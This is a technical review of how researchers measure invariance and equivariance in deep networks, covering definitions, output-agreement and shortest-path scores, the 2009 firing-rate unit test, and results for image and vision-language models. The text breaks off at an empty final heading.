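# Methods for measuring the invariances that deep networks learn

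## What it means for a network to be invariant

A deep network is invariant to a change in its input when the change does not affect its response. A classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and cats should give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, since reflection changes the pixels but not the animal. Engineers can build some invariances into a network's architecture. Most others come from training, if at all, and researchers cannot tell from the training procedure alone how complete they are, so they measure them. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) introduced an early method for measuring invariance inside a network, based on how often single units fire.

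### The parts of a network

A network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines numbers from earlier layers, using weights learned in training, and passes the results on. Each of these results is called a unit, and its value for a particular input is called its activation.

Even small networks have many units. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, count them for a simple image network. Its first layer is convolutional, meaning it slides the same small filters across every position of the image. With H rows, W columns and C filters, this layer produces H × W × C activations. A ReLU step, which replaces negative values with zero, produces as many again, and a last layer of D neurons adds D. For 28 rows, 28 columns, 16 filters and 10 final neurons, the total is 25,098.

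A layer's representation of an input is the vector, or list of numbers, containing all the layer's activations for that input. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, treat a representation as a function that takes an image and returns a vector. A definition stated for a function f then applies to a whole network, one layer or one unit.

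### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an input and t a transformation, that is, a rule that turns one input into another, such as rotating an image by 15 degrees. The function f is invariant to t if, for every x,

f(t(x)) = f(x).

Often this is the wrong thing to want. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, set the dog-and-cat classifier beside an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds. When the image rotates, the boxes ought to rotate with it. A detector whose boxes stayed put would be broken. The property it needs is equivariance:

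f(t(x)) = t'(f(x)).

Here t' is a second rule, which acts on the output and need not resemble t. For example, Quiroga and colleagues draw a case in which rotating the input shifts the output sideways by a distance that depends on the angle. Invariance is the special case in which t' leaves the output unchanged.

One network may need both properties. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the example of a molecule described by the positions of its atoms. Rotating the molecule doesn't change its total energy, but the forces on the atoms rotate with it. A network that predicts both should therefore be invariant in its energy output and equivariant in its force output.

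Equivariance requires the same t' to work for every input, but this requirement can be too easy to meet. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that if f is invertible, so that the representation determines the image, a suitable t' always exists, because it can recover the image, transform it, and compute the new representation. They therefore also require t' to be simple, for instance linear. Their clearest example is an older, hand-designed image description that counts edge directions in a grid of small cells. Mirroring the image swaps the cells from left to right and, within each cell, swaps the counts for mirrored directions, so t' only reorders the counts.

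Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image's edges and from sampling. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that shifting the input shifts the layer's output by the same amount, and that pooling over all positions then removes the dependence on position. For example, if a filter responds with 0, 1, 0 at three positions and the object moves one place to the right, the response becomes 0, 0, 1, but the maximum is still 1.

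Other symmetries are harder to obtain. Lippmann and Hamprecht show this with ReLU and a half turn of the plane. ReLU leaves the point (1, 1) unchanged, and a half turn then takes it to (−1, −1). If the half turn comes first, ReLU sends (−1, −1) to (0, 0). The results differ, so ReLU does not commute with the rotation.

### Groups and orbits

Many families of transformations that researchers test are groups. Roughly, this means that applying one member after another has the same effect as a single member, that every member has an inverse that undoes it, and that doing nothing counts as a member. For example, the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the family produces. Under these rotations, the orbit of a picture contains four versions, or fewer if the picture is symmetric. When the family is a group, each input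 belongs to exactly one orbit. An invariant function gives the same output for all inputs in the same orbit.

Many interesting changes do not form a group. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, mention photographs of an object that turns in three dimensions, where the new picture depends on surfaces the old one did not show. Sets of small changes also fail to form a group, because repeating a small change can produce a large one. If a network were exactly invariant, on every possible image, to rotations of up to 15 degrees, twelve such rotations would make it invariant to a 180-degree turn, and it could not distinguish a 6 from a 9. Kvinge and colleagues left the digit 9 out of their rotated test images because of this resemblance.

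Exact invariance to small changes alone is therefore impossible to ask for, as *Geometric Deep Learning* observes of small deformations. What one can ask is that the response should change little when the input changes little. The book's version of this weaker demand, approximate invariance, reads

‖f(t(x)) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · c(t) · ‖x‖,

where the double bars measure the size of a vector, C is a constant, and c(t) says how far t is from the transformations that ought to have no effect at all. For those c(t) is zero, and the formula returns to exact invariance.

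The task, not mathematics, determines which transformations should have no effect. A pathologist can place a tissue slide under the microscope either way up, so a network that analyzes such slides should treat mirror images alike. Mirroring a road sign, however, may change its meaning.

### Selectivity

Perfect invariance is easy to obtain. A function that returns 5 for every input is invariant to every transformation, but it is useless. Any measure based only on invariance will give this function the highest possible score.

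It lacks selectivity. Anselmi and colleagues call a representation invariant if inputs in the same orbit always have the same representation, and selective if the converse holds, so that inputs with the same representation always lie in the same orbit. A function with two inputs, x1 and x2, can illustrate the difference. If the transformation swaps them, (1, 3) and (3, 1) share an orbit, while (2, 2) and (1, 5) each belong to a different one.

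| Function | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| smaller number, then larger | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 5 |

The first function changes when the inputs are swapped. The other three are invariant to the swap, so they would get the same score on a test that only swapped the inputs. But they retain different amounts of information. The constant retains nothing about the inputs, while sorting loses only their order. The sum is in between, because it is also invariant to moving any amount from x1 to x2. For example, it gives (2, 2) and (1, 3) the same value, although no swap turns one into the other. This extra invariance does no harm if only the total matters.

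A good classifier is not selective by the strict definition, because it should give two different dogs the same label. Under a looser, more useful definition, a response is selective if it differs between inputs that differ in what matters for the task. For example, a unit that detects faces should keep responding as the face rotates and stop responding when there is no face. Goodfellow and colleagues used this looser sense when they wrote that an ideal feature should be "both robust and selective". Their firing-rate test guards against units that are always on.

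The danger is a practical one, because real networks can come close to the constant function. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared an untrained network with trained ones on sets of points in the plane. The untrained network's response to its input was over 700 times flatter than that of the others. An existing equivariance score nevertheless ranked it as the most equivariant of four networks, and put last the one whose architecture guaranteed exact rotation equivariance. (A wrong assumption in the score about how the output should transform explains the last place.)

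### From the features to the output

Networks often divide naturally into a feature extractor, f1, which turns the input into a representation, and a classifier, f2, which turns that representation into an answer. The whole network computes f(x) = f2(f1(x)). In ResNet50, a widely used image network, f1 can be all the main blocks of layers and f2 the final step that converts the features into class probabilities. Kvinge and colleagues prove two facts about such a division.

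First, if the features are exactly invariant, so is the output. If f1(t(x)) = f1(x), the classifier receives the same numbers for x and t(x), so it gives the same answer. Exact invariance at one layer therefore persists through every later layer, provided all the information passes through that layer. A connection that skips the layer could carry the difference between x and t(x) past it.

The second fact is that the output can be invariant although the features are not. One example proves it. Let f be the average of two numbers, which does not change when they swap places. Compute it in two steps:

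f1(x1, x2) = (2·x1, x2), and then f2(u, v) = (u + 2v)/4.

The features are (2, 3) for the input (1, 3) and (6, 1) for (3, 1), so the first step is not invariant to swapping the inputs. The second step, f2, gives the same value for both, since (2 + 6)/4 = 2 and (6 + 2)/4 = 2. But f2 is not invariant to swapping its own two inputs, as it gives 2 for (2, 3) and 1.75 for (3, 2). Only the two steps together are invariant. Swapping the original inputs always turns features (u, v) into (2v, u/2), which is equivariance with an unfamiliar t', and f2 has the same value before and after that change. Convolution followed by pooling works similarly.

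If rotating an image changes a network's output, the network's features must have changed too, but the features can also change without affecting the output.

Trained networks are seldom exactly invariant, and approximate invariance at one layer does not guarantee approximate invariance at later layers. Suppose that rotating an image moves its representation by a distance of 0.01. How much the output moves depends on the layers that follow, and in particular on their Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Ten further layers with a constant of 2 each could turn 0.01 into about 10. They could also shrink it to zero, since the constant is only an upper bound.

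Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, prove a general bound of this kind. If E stands for the worst equivariance error over all the transformations in a group, and L1 and L2 for the Lipschitz constants of the two parts, then

E(f) ≤ L2 · E(f1) + L1 · E(f2).

With more layers, the total error is a sum in which each layer's error is multiplied by the constants of all the other layers. *VN-Transformer* (2022) describes the same process layer by layer in a network for three-dimensional points, where each layer amplifies the error from the previous layer and adds its own. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) notes that other layers may just as well reduce an error. If a classifier reports only its top class, even a very small remaining difference can change its answer, for example when two classes are at 50.1 and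 49.9 percent.

Kvinge and colleagues observed that equivariance decayed with depth in ordinary convolutional networks, and decayed more strongly in networks with rotation equivariance built in. They conjecture that the decay comes from small interpolation errors that accumulate. Interpolation estimates pixel values when an image is rotated by an angle, such as 45 degrees, that does not map the pixel grid onto itself.

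### Output, layer or unit

"The network is invariant to rotation" can mean at least three things: that the final output stays the same when the input is rotated, that the representation at some layer does, or that a particular unit does. A layer is exactly invariant only if every one of its units is, so one invariant unit is weak evidence that the whole layer is invariant. A layer can carry invariant information even if its units change. If one unit holds x1 and another holds x2, swapping the inputs changes both units, but the next layer can add them to get a value that stays the same.

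In networks with random weights, invariance measured at the output can differ widely from invariance measured in the features. When Kvinge and colleagues rotated the test images, the output probabilities of untrained networks changed far less than those of trained networks, with or without built-in rotation equivariance. But the untrained networks' features were much less invariant than those of either kind of trained network. The researchers suspect that the untrained networks' outputs were steady because they were insensitive to the input in general, much like a constant function.

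Where one applies the transformation also matters. One can rotate the image and measure how a deep layer's output changes, or transform that layer's input directly and measure the same thing. Quiroga and colleagues describe both options and choose the first, transforming only the input to the whole network.

### What accuracy leaves out

Testing a network's accuracy on transformed inputs is useful, but it does not measure invariance directly, because accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. A classifier might score 90 percent on a set of images and 90 percent on rotated copies, but misclassify different images each time. Its answer would then have changed for a fifth of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues also objected that performance on the final task cannot identify which specific invariances a feature has, and gives little guidance on how to improve a given layer.

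Networks with similar accuracy can also differ internally. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten rotation-equivariant ones on rotated handwritten digits. All twenty scored above 98 percent on the test set, but the two kinds differed markedly in how their layers responded to rotation.

The question has become more pressing as designers have moved away from guaranteed symmetry. Berndt and Stühmer point to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as the most prominent recent model without an equivariant architecture. It relies on augmentation, which means training with transformed copies of the data. Schlesinger and colleagues note that augmentation encourages equivariance without ensuring it, and earlier studies linked errors on inputs far from the training data to a network's failure to learn equivariance. The features in particular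 are also worth examining because engineers often keep a trained feature extractor and fit a new classifier to it for another task. The features keep their invariances, including any that suited the old task but harm performance on the new one.

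## Choosing the transformation and the test inputs, and testing the output

A claim that a network is invariant means little unless it specifies the transformation, its range and the test inputs. A network can be invariant for one choice of these and not for another, so researchers have to choose them before they pick a score.

### The transformation and its range

A fair test of invariance uses a transformation that should not change the correct answer. Small transformations are safest. Moving a photograph by one pixel does not change its correct label, so any change in the network's label is a failure of invariance. Large transformations show how far an invariance extends, but they may also change the correct answer, as when a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, met this problem with vision-language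 models, which answer questions about images in words. Rotating a photograph should not affect whether a man in it is wearing a gray suit, but it may affect whether a sculpture faces left. They therefore had another model sort the questions by whether rotation could change the answer, and scored the two groups separately. Many answers changed even where rotation should have made no difference.

A test can shift an image by whole pixels or by fractions of a pixel. A whole-pixel shift moves the pixel values without altering them, whereas a fractional shift requires computing new values between them. Real objects rarely move by a whole number of pixels, so fractional shifts are closer to what a camera records. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) shows that the choice can change how networks rank. The paper compares versions of a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image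 into patches and combines information across them. One version, which guarantees the same prediction after any whole-pixel shift, kept its prediction for 100 percent of images under whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5 percent under half-pixel shifts. Another version, designed with fractional shifts in mind, kept its prediction for 99.2 and 98.7 percent, respectively. A test with only whole-pixel shifts would have ranked the first version higher, although the second is better for most practical purposes.

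All these shifts were cyclic, so columns pushed out at one edge reappeared at the other. Cyclic shifts lose no information and form a group, but no camera produces them. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the view and a new strip enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitate this by moving a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel image. They found that a one-pixel move could noticeably change the representation of about one image in ten, even in a network designed to withstand cyclic shifts. The drawback of crop shifts is that they also change the content slightly, although one column out of 224 is less than half a percent of the picture.

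Crop shifts do not form a group, because the lost strip cannot be recovered from what remains. The same is true of pasting an object onto a new background. With a small group such as the quarter turns, a researcher can test every member, and it does not matter which version of the picture comes first. There is no complete list of backgrounds, so a result holds only for the ones tried. Such changes are still worth testing, since they are common in use. Rosenfeld and colleagues also printed red text near the center of their images, for example an instruction to answer "No". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed at least one answer for 92 percent of the images, against 19 percent for sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. Whether this is a failure of invariance is debatable, because the text adds something to the picture that a reader might reasonably take into account. (Rewording the question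 is another change without a group structure, and it has its own difficulties.)

### The test images

The test images matter as much as the transformation. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six trained convolutional networks by moving 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, by one pixel. In one procedure, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square. This resembles how the networks were trained but discards part of the picture. In another, they shrank the whole photograph, placed it on a black canvas, and moved it there. This keeps all the content but gives the network an unusual-looking input.

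In the five networks for which Azulay and Weiss tabulate results, the top prediction changed for about 5 to 14 percent of images with cropping and 11 to 29 percent with the black canvas. With the canvas, the probability of the top class moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, including images whose prediction stayed the same, so these were not all near ties between two classes. Convolution alone should have prevented this, but Azulay and Weiss attribute the failure largely to subsampling, where a layer keeps only some positions of its output. The resulting distortion is called aliasing.

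They suspected that the black canvas did worse because its images looked less like the training data. To check, they used features from one of the networks to measure how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest training images. For the most typical images, a one-pixel shift had almost no effect. For the least typical, it changed the prediction nearly 30 percent of the time, even with cropping. Photographers tend to center their subjects, and ImageNet's photos of Tibetan terriers are mostly close-ups of a centered face. The networks had apparently learned to ignore shifts in pictures framed this way.

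Images like those in the training set are the right choice for predicting how a network will behave in familiar conditions, but they can make a narrow invariance look general. To test whether an invariance is general, researchers use shifted data, which differ systematically from the training set. For example, *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) tests networks on sketches, blurred pictures and artistic renditions as well as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

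A single photograph is not enough to test rotations in depth, because it does not show the object's hidden side. Rendering a 3D model solves this and lets the experimenter set the angle exactly. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) uses both photo-realistic scenes and Shepard-Metzler objects, the angular block figures used in psychology. Simple figures isolate the rotation, but a network may treat them differently from the images it was trained on. Natural video shows realistic changes of view, but the experimenter has less control over them.

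### Damage from the transformation itself

Rotating a square image by 45 degrees also pushes its corners outside the frame, and interpolation blurs the rest. If the network's response changes, the cause may be the missing corners or the blur rather than the rotation.

The simplest precaution is to use only quarter turns, as Deng and colleagues did, because they reorder the pixels without losing information. This also makes a failure easier to interpret, since interpolation of the image cannot have caused it. For example, *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a test of DINOv2, a Meta network trained on images without labels. The test transforms the image, computes its features, undoes the transformation on the features, and uses them to label each region of the picture. The overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 without any transformation, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter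 turn.

Quarter turns don't test the angles in between, however. For those angles, Schlesinger and colleagues measured the damage from rotation directly by applying their score to raw pixels, with no network. The score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the pairwise similarities within one set of representations match those within another. They compared 128 images of handwritten digits with their rotated copies. If rotation only reorders pixels, CKA is exactly 1, so 1 − CKA gives the error due to damage alone.

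This floor was zero at quarter turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 at the other multiples of 22.5 degrees. The researchers then measured a network layer built to be equivariant to those sixteen rotations. Its error was two to four times the floor, so the layer had amplified the interpolation error. Both errors vanished on a finer pixel grid, so they were artifacts of sampling. In a separate sweep through all angles in half-degree steps, the errors peaked at 0.04 for a network with sixteen built-in rotations and at 0.51 for one with none. Even the smaller peak is about 300 times the floor, too large for interpolation to explain.

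The floor is this low because CKA measures only which images resemble each other, and interpolation hardly affects that, even though it alters every image a little. A low floor therefore doesn't mean that the images are almost intact. Schlesinger and colleagues compared a network's features with what exact equivariance required at a rotation of about 115 degrees and found a relative error of 0.134, while CKA was still 0.9994. A different score will have a different floor, so the raw pixels and the network need to be measured with the same score.

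### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

The oldest output test plots accuracy against the size of the transformation. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) did this for two image networks, AlexNet and a ResNet, in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, using shifts, rotations, zooms, blur, noise and other changes. Each change had little effect on either network up to a threshold, which depended on the transformation and the class of object. Rotating an orange did not change the networks' confidence in classifying it. For objects with mirror symmetry, confidence fell with rotation and then recovered at 180 degrees. These curves partly reflect the symmetry of the objects, since a rotated orange looks much like the original and a network needs no learned invariance to treat the two alike.

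Accuracy curves need labeled images and can hide changes in individual answers. Comparing the prediction for each image with the prediction for its transformed copy avoids both problems. Shifman and Weiss define two versions of this comparison. Let [f(t(x)) = f(x)] be 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. Then

consistency = average over x and t of [f(t(x)) = f(x)],

worst-case agreement = average over x of the minimum over t of [f(t(x)) = f(x)].

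A worst-case measure counts an image only if no allowed transformation changes the label the network gives it. The result can differ a great deal from a measure based on random transformations. Michaeli and Soudry's unmodified small transformer kept its prediction under a random whole-pixel shift for 83.7 percent of images. Its ordinary accuracy was 70.4 percent, but it classified only 50.9 percent of images correctly at every one of 169 positions within six pixels of the original. Adding transformations can lower a worst-case figure but not raise it, so the figure can't be interpreted without the list of transformations tried.

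Plain agreement ignores confidence. Two hesitant guesses that happen to coincide count as much as two firm ones. Deng and colleagues therefore proposed effective invariance. If p and p' are the probabilities that the network gives to its top class for the original and for the copy, then

EI = √(p · p') if the top classes agree, and 0 if they do not.

For example, two "dog" predictions at 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.6, two at 0.3 score 0.3, and a prediction that changes from "dog" to "cat" scores 0. Measuring the distance between the two lists of probabilities instead can go wrong, because two nearly flat lists are close even if their top classes differ.

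Across 150 networks, the rotation score rose with accuracy, with correlations above 0.9 on ImageNet and several shifted test sets, so the score is useful for choosing a network when no labels are available. The correlation is weaker evidence that invariance itself improves accuracy, because accurate networks are often confident and confidence directly affects the score. When Deng and colleagues instead used a standard distance between the probabilities, the correlation remained good on the ordinary photographs but was weak on the artistic renditions.

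A constant function would score perfectly on all of these agreement measures, so they need to be used alongside either accuracy or a test on pairs of inputs that should produce different outputs.

### The shortest path to a different label

One can also look for the smallest transformation that changes the answer. This is the idea of Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*. For an image x and a classifier f, their score is

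Δ(x) = the minimum of d(e, t)/‖x‖ over all t with f(t(x)) ≠ f(x),

where e is the transformation that does nothing and d is a distance between transformations. A larger score means more invariance, and averaging over many images gives a score for the classifier.

Choosing d is difficult because degrees and pixels have no common unit, so a rotation can't simply be added to a shift. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel gives a common unit, but once an object has moved far enough not to overlap its old position, moving it farther and rotating it as well makes no difference to the comparison. Fawzi and Frossard instead treat all transformed versions of x as a curved surface and measure the shortest path from x to t(x) that stays on it. The length of a path is the sum of the small pixel changes along it.

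The computation works outward from the original image:

1. Lay a grid over the transformations, for example in steps of half a pixel and 9 degrees. Give the original distance zero and every other point an infinite distance.
2. Take the unvisited point with the smallest distance and run the classifier on the corresponding picture.
3. If the label differs from the original one, stop. The distance divided by ‖x‖ is the score.
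4. Otherwise update the distances of the neighboring points and return to step 2.

This method is almost Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest routes on a road network, except that the path may cut between grid points. Fawzi and Frossard applied it to four classifiers of handwritten digits. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier, one with straight boundaries between classes and the other with curved ones. The third was a small convolutional network, and the fourth used a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters designed for invariance.

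| | Linear SVM | Curved SVM | Convolutional | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Rotation and scaling | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| All combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last two classifiers make about the same number of errors, but the scattering transform tolerates larger shifts. Every classifier has its lowest value in the bottom row, as expected, because combined transformations can reach a wrong label over a shorter distance.

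On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, invariance increased with depth. Networks with one, two and three convolutional layers had test errors of 35.6, 25.0 and 22.7 percent. The third layer improved accuracy only slightly but raised the invariance score strongly. For an image with an average score, though, even the three-layer network changed its label after a transformation that was hard to see by eye.

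Augmenting the training set with randomly shifted, scaled and rotated digits also raised the curved SVM's score by about half. This put it ahead of the convolutional network, which had been trained without augmentation. But the added digits came from the same family of transformations as the test. Azulay and Weiss varied the training and test transformations separately on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on shrunken pictures placed on black and another on enlarged, cropped ones, and each became steadier mainly within its own training range. These experiments suggest that augmentation works well only over the range it covers.

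Manitest is practical only for transformations with few parameters, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with their number. Fawzi and Frossard intend it for up to about six. It also needs a continuous path from the original image to the transformed copy, and replacing the background does not provide one.

### How recent vision models do

Larger networks and training sets have reduced the sensitivity to small shifts but not removed it. Shifman and Weiss shifted the crop of 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and checked whether this changed the label each network gave. They also used each network's representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether the shift changed the match. The table gives the percentage of images for which each result stayed the same. ConvNeXt-L is a large modern convolutional network, and OpenCLIP learned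 from images paired with captions.

| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Nearest picture, random shift | Nearest picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

DINOv2 looks nearly invariant when judged by its labels, but for more than a third of the images, some one-pixel shift changes which picture has the closest representation. This nearest-picture test is very strict, because a tiny change in the representation can swap two pictures that are almost equally close. The test therefore does not measure how far the representation moved.

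Vision-language models show the same gap between average and worst case. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling so that answers would not vary for unrelated reasons. Sideways shifts changed 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 7 percent of those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the share of images with at least one changed answer was 19 percent for GPT-4o and 17 percent for Gemini. Stable answers were also more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, correctly answered 79 percent of all questions and 88 percent of those on which no change to the image altered its answer.

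In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave newer models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half the pairs did not match, which exposes a model that always gives the same answer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered no for every pair of handwritten English letters, so it was right about all the mismatched pairs and none of the others. GPT-5.2 recognized 99 percent of photographs and 85 percent of sketches that had been rotated by quarter turns. It recognized only 70 percent of rotated characters from 50 scripts, but those were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, so the angle may account for part of the drop.

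Recognizing a rotation is a different task from giving the same answer before and after it. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many of the vision-language models it covers could read a picture both upright and upside down, but could not work out from the upright picture what a half turn would produce. Correct answers on both views are therefore evidence of invariance at the output, but little evidence that a model can relate one view to the other.

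Results for changes of viewpoint depend on how a network was trained. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), DINO networks, which learn by matching altered copies of the same image, labeled object parts more consistently across views than networks trained to match images with text.

### Where the invariance arises

An output test examines only the network's outputs. As Quiroga and colleagues point out, accuracy-based methods do not show how the network represents an invariance internally. Two networks might give equally stable labels when an object is rotated, even if one discards the object's orientation in its first few layers and the other keeps it until the final classifier.

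Azulay and Weiss trained a separate classifier on each of many layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5 percent of the time, and the figure rose with depth. This does not necessarily contradict the Manitest result that deeper networks are more invariant, because Azulay and Weiss compared layers within large networks under a tiny shift, while the Manitest experiment compared whole small networks by how large a transformation they could withstand. The added classifiers also make the layer results harder to interpret, because each may ignore or amplify changes in the layer below it.

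Testing only the last layer can also be misleading, because its results may not hold for earlier layers. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, most of the networks had the information needed for the photo-realistic scenes in their early and middle layers but lost it toward the end. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was the exception.

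## Scoring single units

Scoring units one at a time is the most direct way to locate an invariance inside a network. In 2009, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a firing-rate test that treats each unit as a detector, which should respond strongly when its feature is present and weakly otherwise. The test classifies the unit as either firing or not firing, and counts how often it keeps firing when the input changes.

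### The firing-rate test

For one unit, the test has five steps:

1. Feed the network random inputs and choose a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds on 1 percent of them. The unit fires when its activation is above the threshold, and the share of random inputs on which it fires is its global firing rate, G.
2. Find the inputs that drive the unit nearly to its maximum.
3. Make transformed copies of each of these inputs, keeping the changes small, such as rotations of less than 15 degrees.
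4. Work out the share of copies on which the unit fires, and average it over the inputs from step 2. This is the local firing rate, L.
5. Divide to get the score, S = L/G.

A unit that fires on 30 percent of the transformed copies scores 0.30/0.01 = 30. A unit that fires on every copy gets the maximum score of 100. A unit that fires on 1 percent of the copies, the same rate as on random inputs, scores 1.

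A unit that is always on gets a low score. A constant activation exceeds a given threshold either always or never, so no threshold gives a global rate of exactly 1 percent. In such cases, Goodfellow and colleagues accept a global rate above 1 percent. The constant unit's global rate is 100 percent, so its score is 1/1 = 1.

Some units signal their feature with a low activation rather than a high one. The test therefore scores each unit twice, once with the sign of its activation reversed, and keeps the better score. It skips this step for networks trained to keep average activations low, because their units naturally signal a feature with a high activation.

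The score for a whole network is the average over the best-scoring units in its deepest layer, for example the top 20 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues leave out the rest because a good representation might use some units for an object's identity, some for its position and some for its orientation. The orientation units have to change when the object rotates, and this should not lower the network's score. Suppose 20 units in a layer of 100 score 80 and the others score 5. The average over all the units is 20, but over the top fifth it is 80. The drawback is that a layer in which all 100 units score 80 gets the same result.

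### Gratings and videos

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the test on two kinds of images. Gratings are patterns of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave:

I(x, y) = b + a · sin(ω(x cos θ + y sin θ − φ)).

Here ω sets how fine the stripes are, θ sets their orientation and φ sets their position, while a sets the contrast and b the average brightness. For each unit, the researchers found a grating that activated it strongly. They then slid the stripes by changing only φ, or rotated them by changing only θ. The experimenter has full control, but a grating can only vary in position, orientation and stripe width.

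To test more complicated changes, they filmed natural scenes at 60 frames per second. The transformed copies of an image patch were the patches at the same place in the picture up to five frames earlier or later, a span of about a sixth of a second. Rotation in depth can be tested with videos that show it, without programming the transformation. The high frame rate was important because the lower layers of a network probably tolerate only small changes in viewpoint, and an existing labeled collection changed the viewpoint in large steps.

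Across 378 small networks, videos of sideways motion gave scores similar to those from sliding gratings. The agreement was weaker for rotation within the picture, for which the researchers had turned the camera by hand, adding other movements. They also checked whether the rotation scores just reflected sideways motion, and found no clear relation between the two sets of scores.

Neighboring video frames look alike, so even a unit with no learned invariance will often keep firing from one frame to the next. A video score well above 1 therefore does not by itself show that a unit has learned an invariance. Comparing the scores of different networks on the same videos is more informative.

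### What the 2009 test found

Most of the networks in the study were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input from the activations of a hidden layer. They were trained on 14-by-14-pixel patches of outdoor photographs. In networks with one hidden layer, two training penalties made a large difference. A sparsity penalty keeps units inactive most of the time, and weight decay keeps the weights small. The network trained without either penalty scored 25.88, averaged over all its units, and the network with the best combination of penalties scored 32.41. The units in the most invariant networks were edge detectors. When nearly all the units in a network had learned the same function, the score was very low.

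Adding layers raised the score less than choosing good penalties did. Goodfellow and colleagues trained 73 networks with one to three layers, using only weight decay, and scored the top fifth of units. They then retrained the best network of each depth 100 times from new random weights. The score rose with depth (p < 10⁻⁶⁰), though with 100 retrainings at each depth, even a small difference can give a tiny p-value. The deeper networks lost a little invariance to shifts and gained more invariance to rotation, both in the image plane and out of it.

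A convolutional deep belief network, an early network with convolution and pooling, improved much more from its first layer to its second:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Gratings, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways motion | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The largest relative gain, about 80 percent, was for rotation in depth, the most complex change in the study. Pooling makes this network tolerate small shifts by design, so the high scores for shifted gratings mainly confirm that the test detects a known invariance. The score of 95.3 is also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a better network to score higher.

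Goodfellow and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those of the autoencoders, because the units cover areas of different sizes. The same caution applies to comparing the table's two columns. A pooling unit covers 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 by 31 in the second, so the same movement shifts the pattern by a smaller fraction of the second unit's width. Some of the gain may come from this difference in size.

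The invariant units mostly kept responding to an edge as it moved, and a high score did not mean that a unit recognized objects. The researchers also measured how much each unit's activation revealed about which of 101 categories a picture belonged to, and none of their networks did well.

### Objections to the threshold and the top share

Quiroga and colleagues raised several objections in 2023. The threshold is a percentile, so finding it requires storing and sorting a unit's activations for every input, which is slow for a network with millions of units. They also saw no justification for choosing 1 percent rather than some other rate. They considered the idea of firing, which comes from biology, to be of limited value for modern networks, whose units pass on graded values.

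A threshold also hides how much a response changes. If the threshold is 4, a unit whose activation falls from 10 to 5 under rotation scores as well as one that stays at 10, even though the first unit now sends half as much signal to the next layer.

They object that Goodfellow and colleagues gave no method for choosing the top share and no evidence that different groups of units specialize in different transformations. The right share might also differ from one transformation to another. But the top share is a way to summarize a layer, so one can drop it and keep the test for single units, or combine it with any other unit score.

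### Comparing two variances

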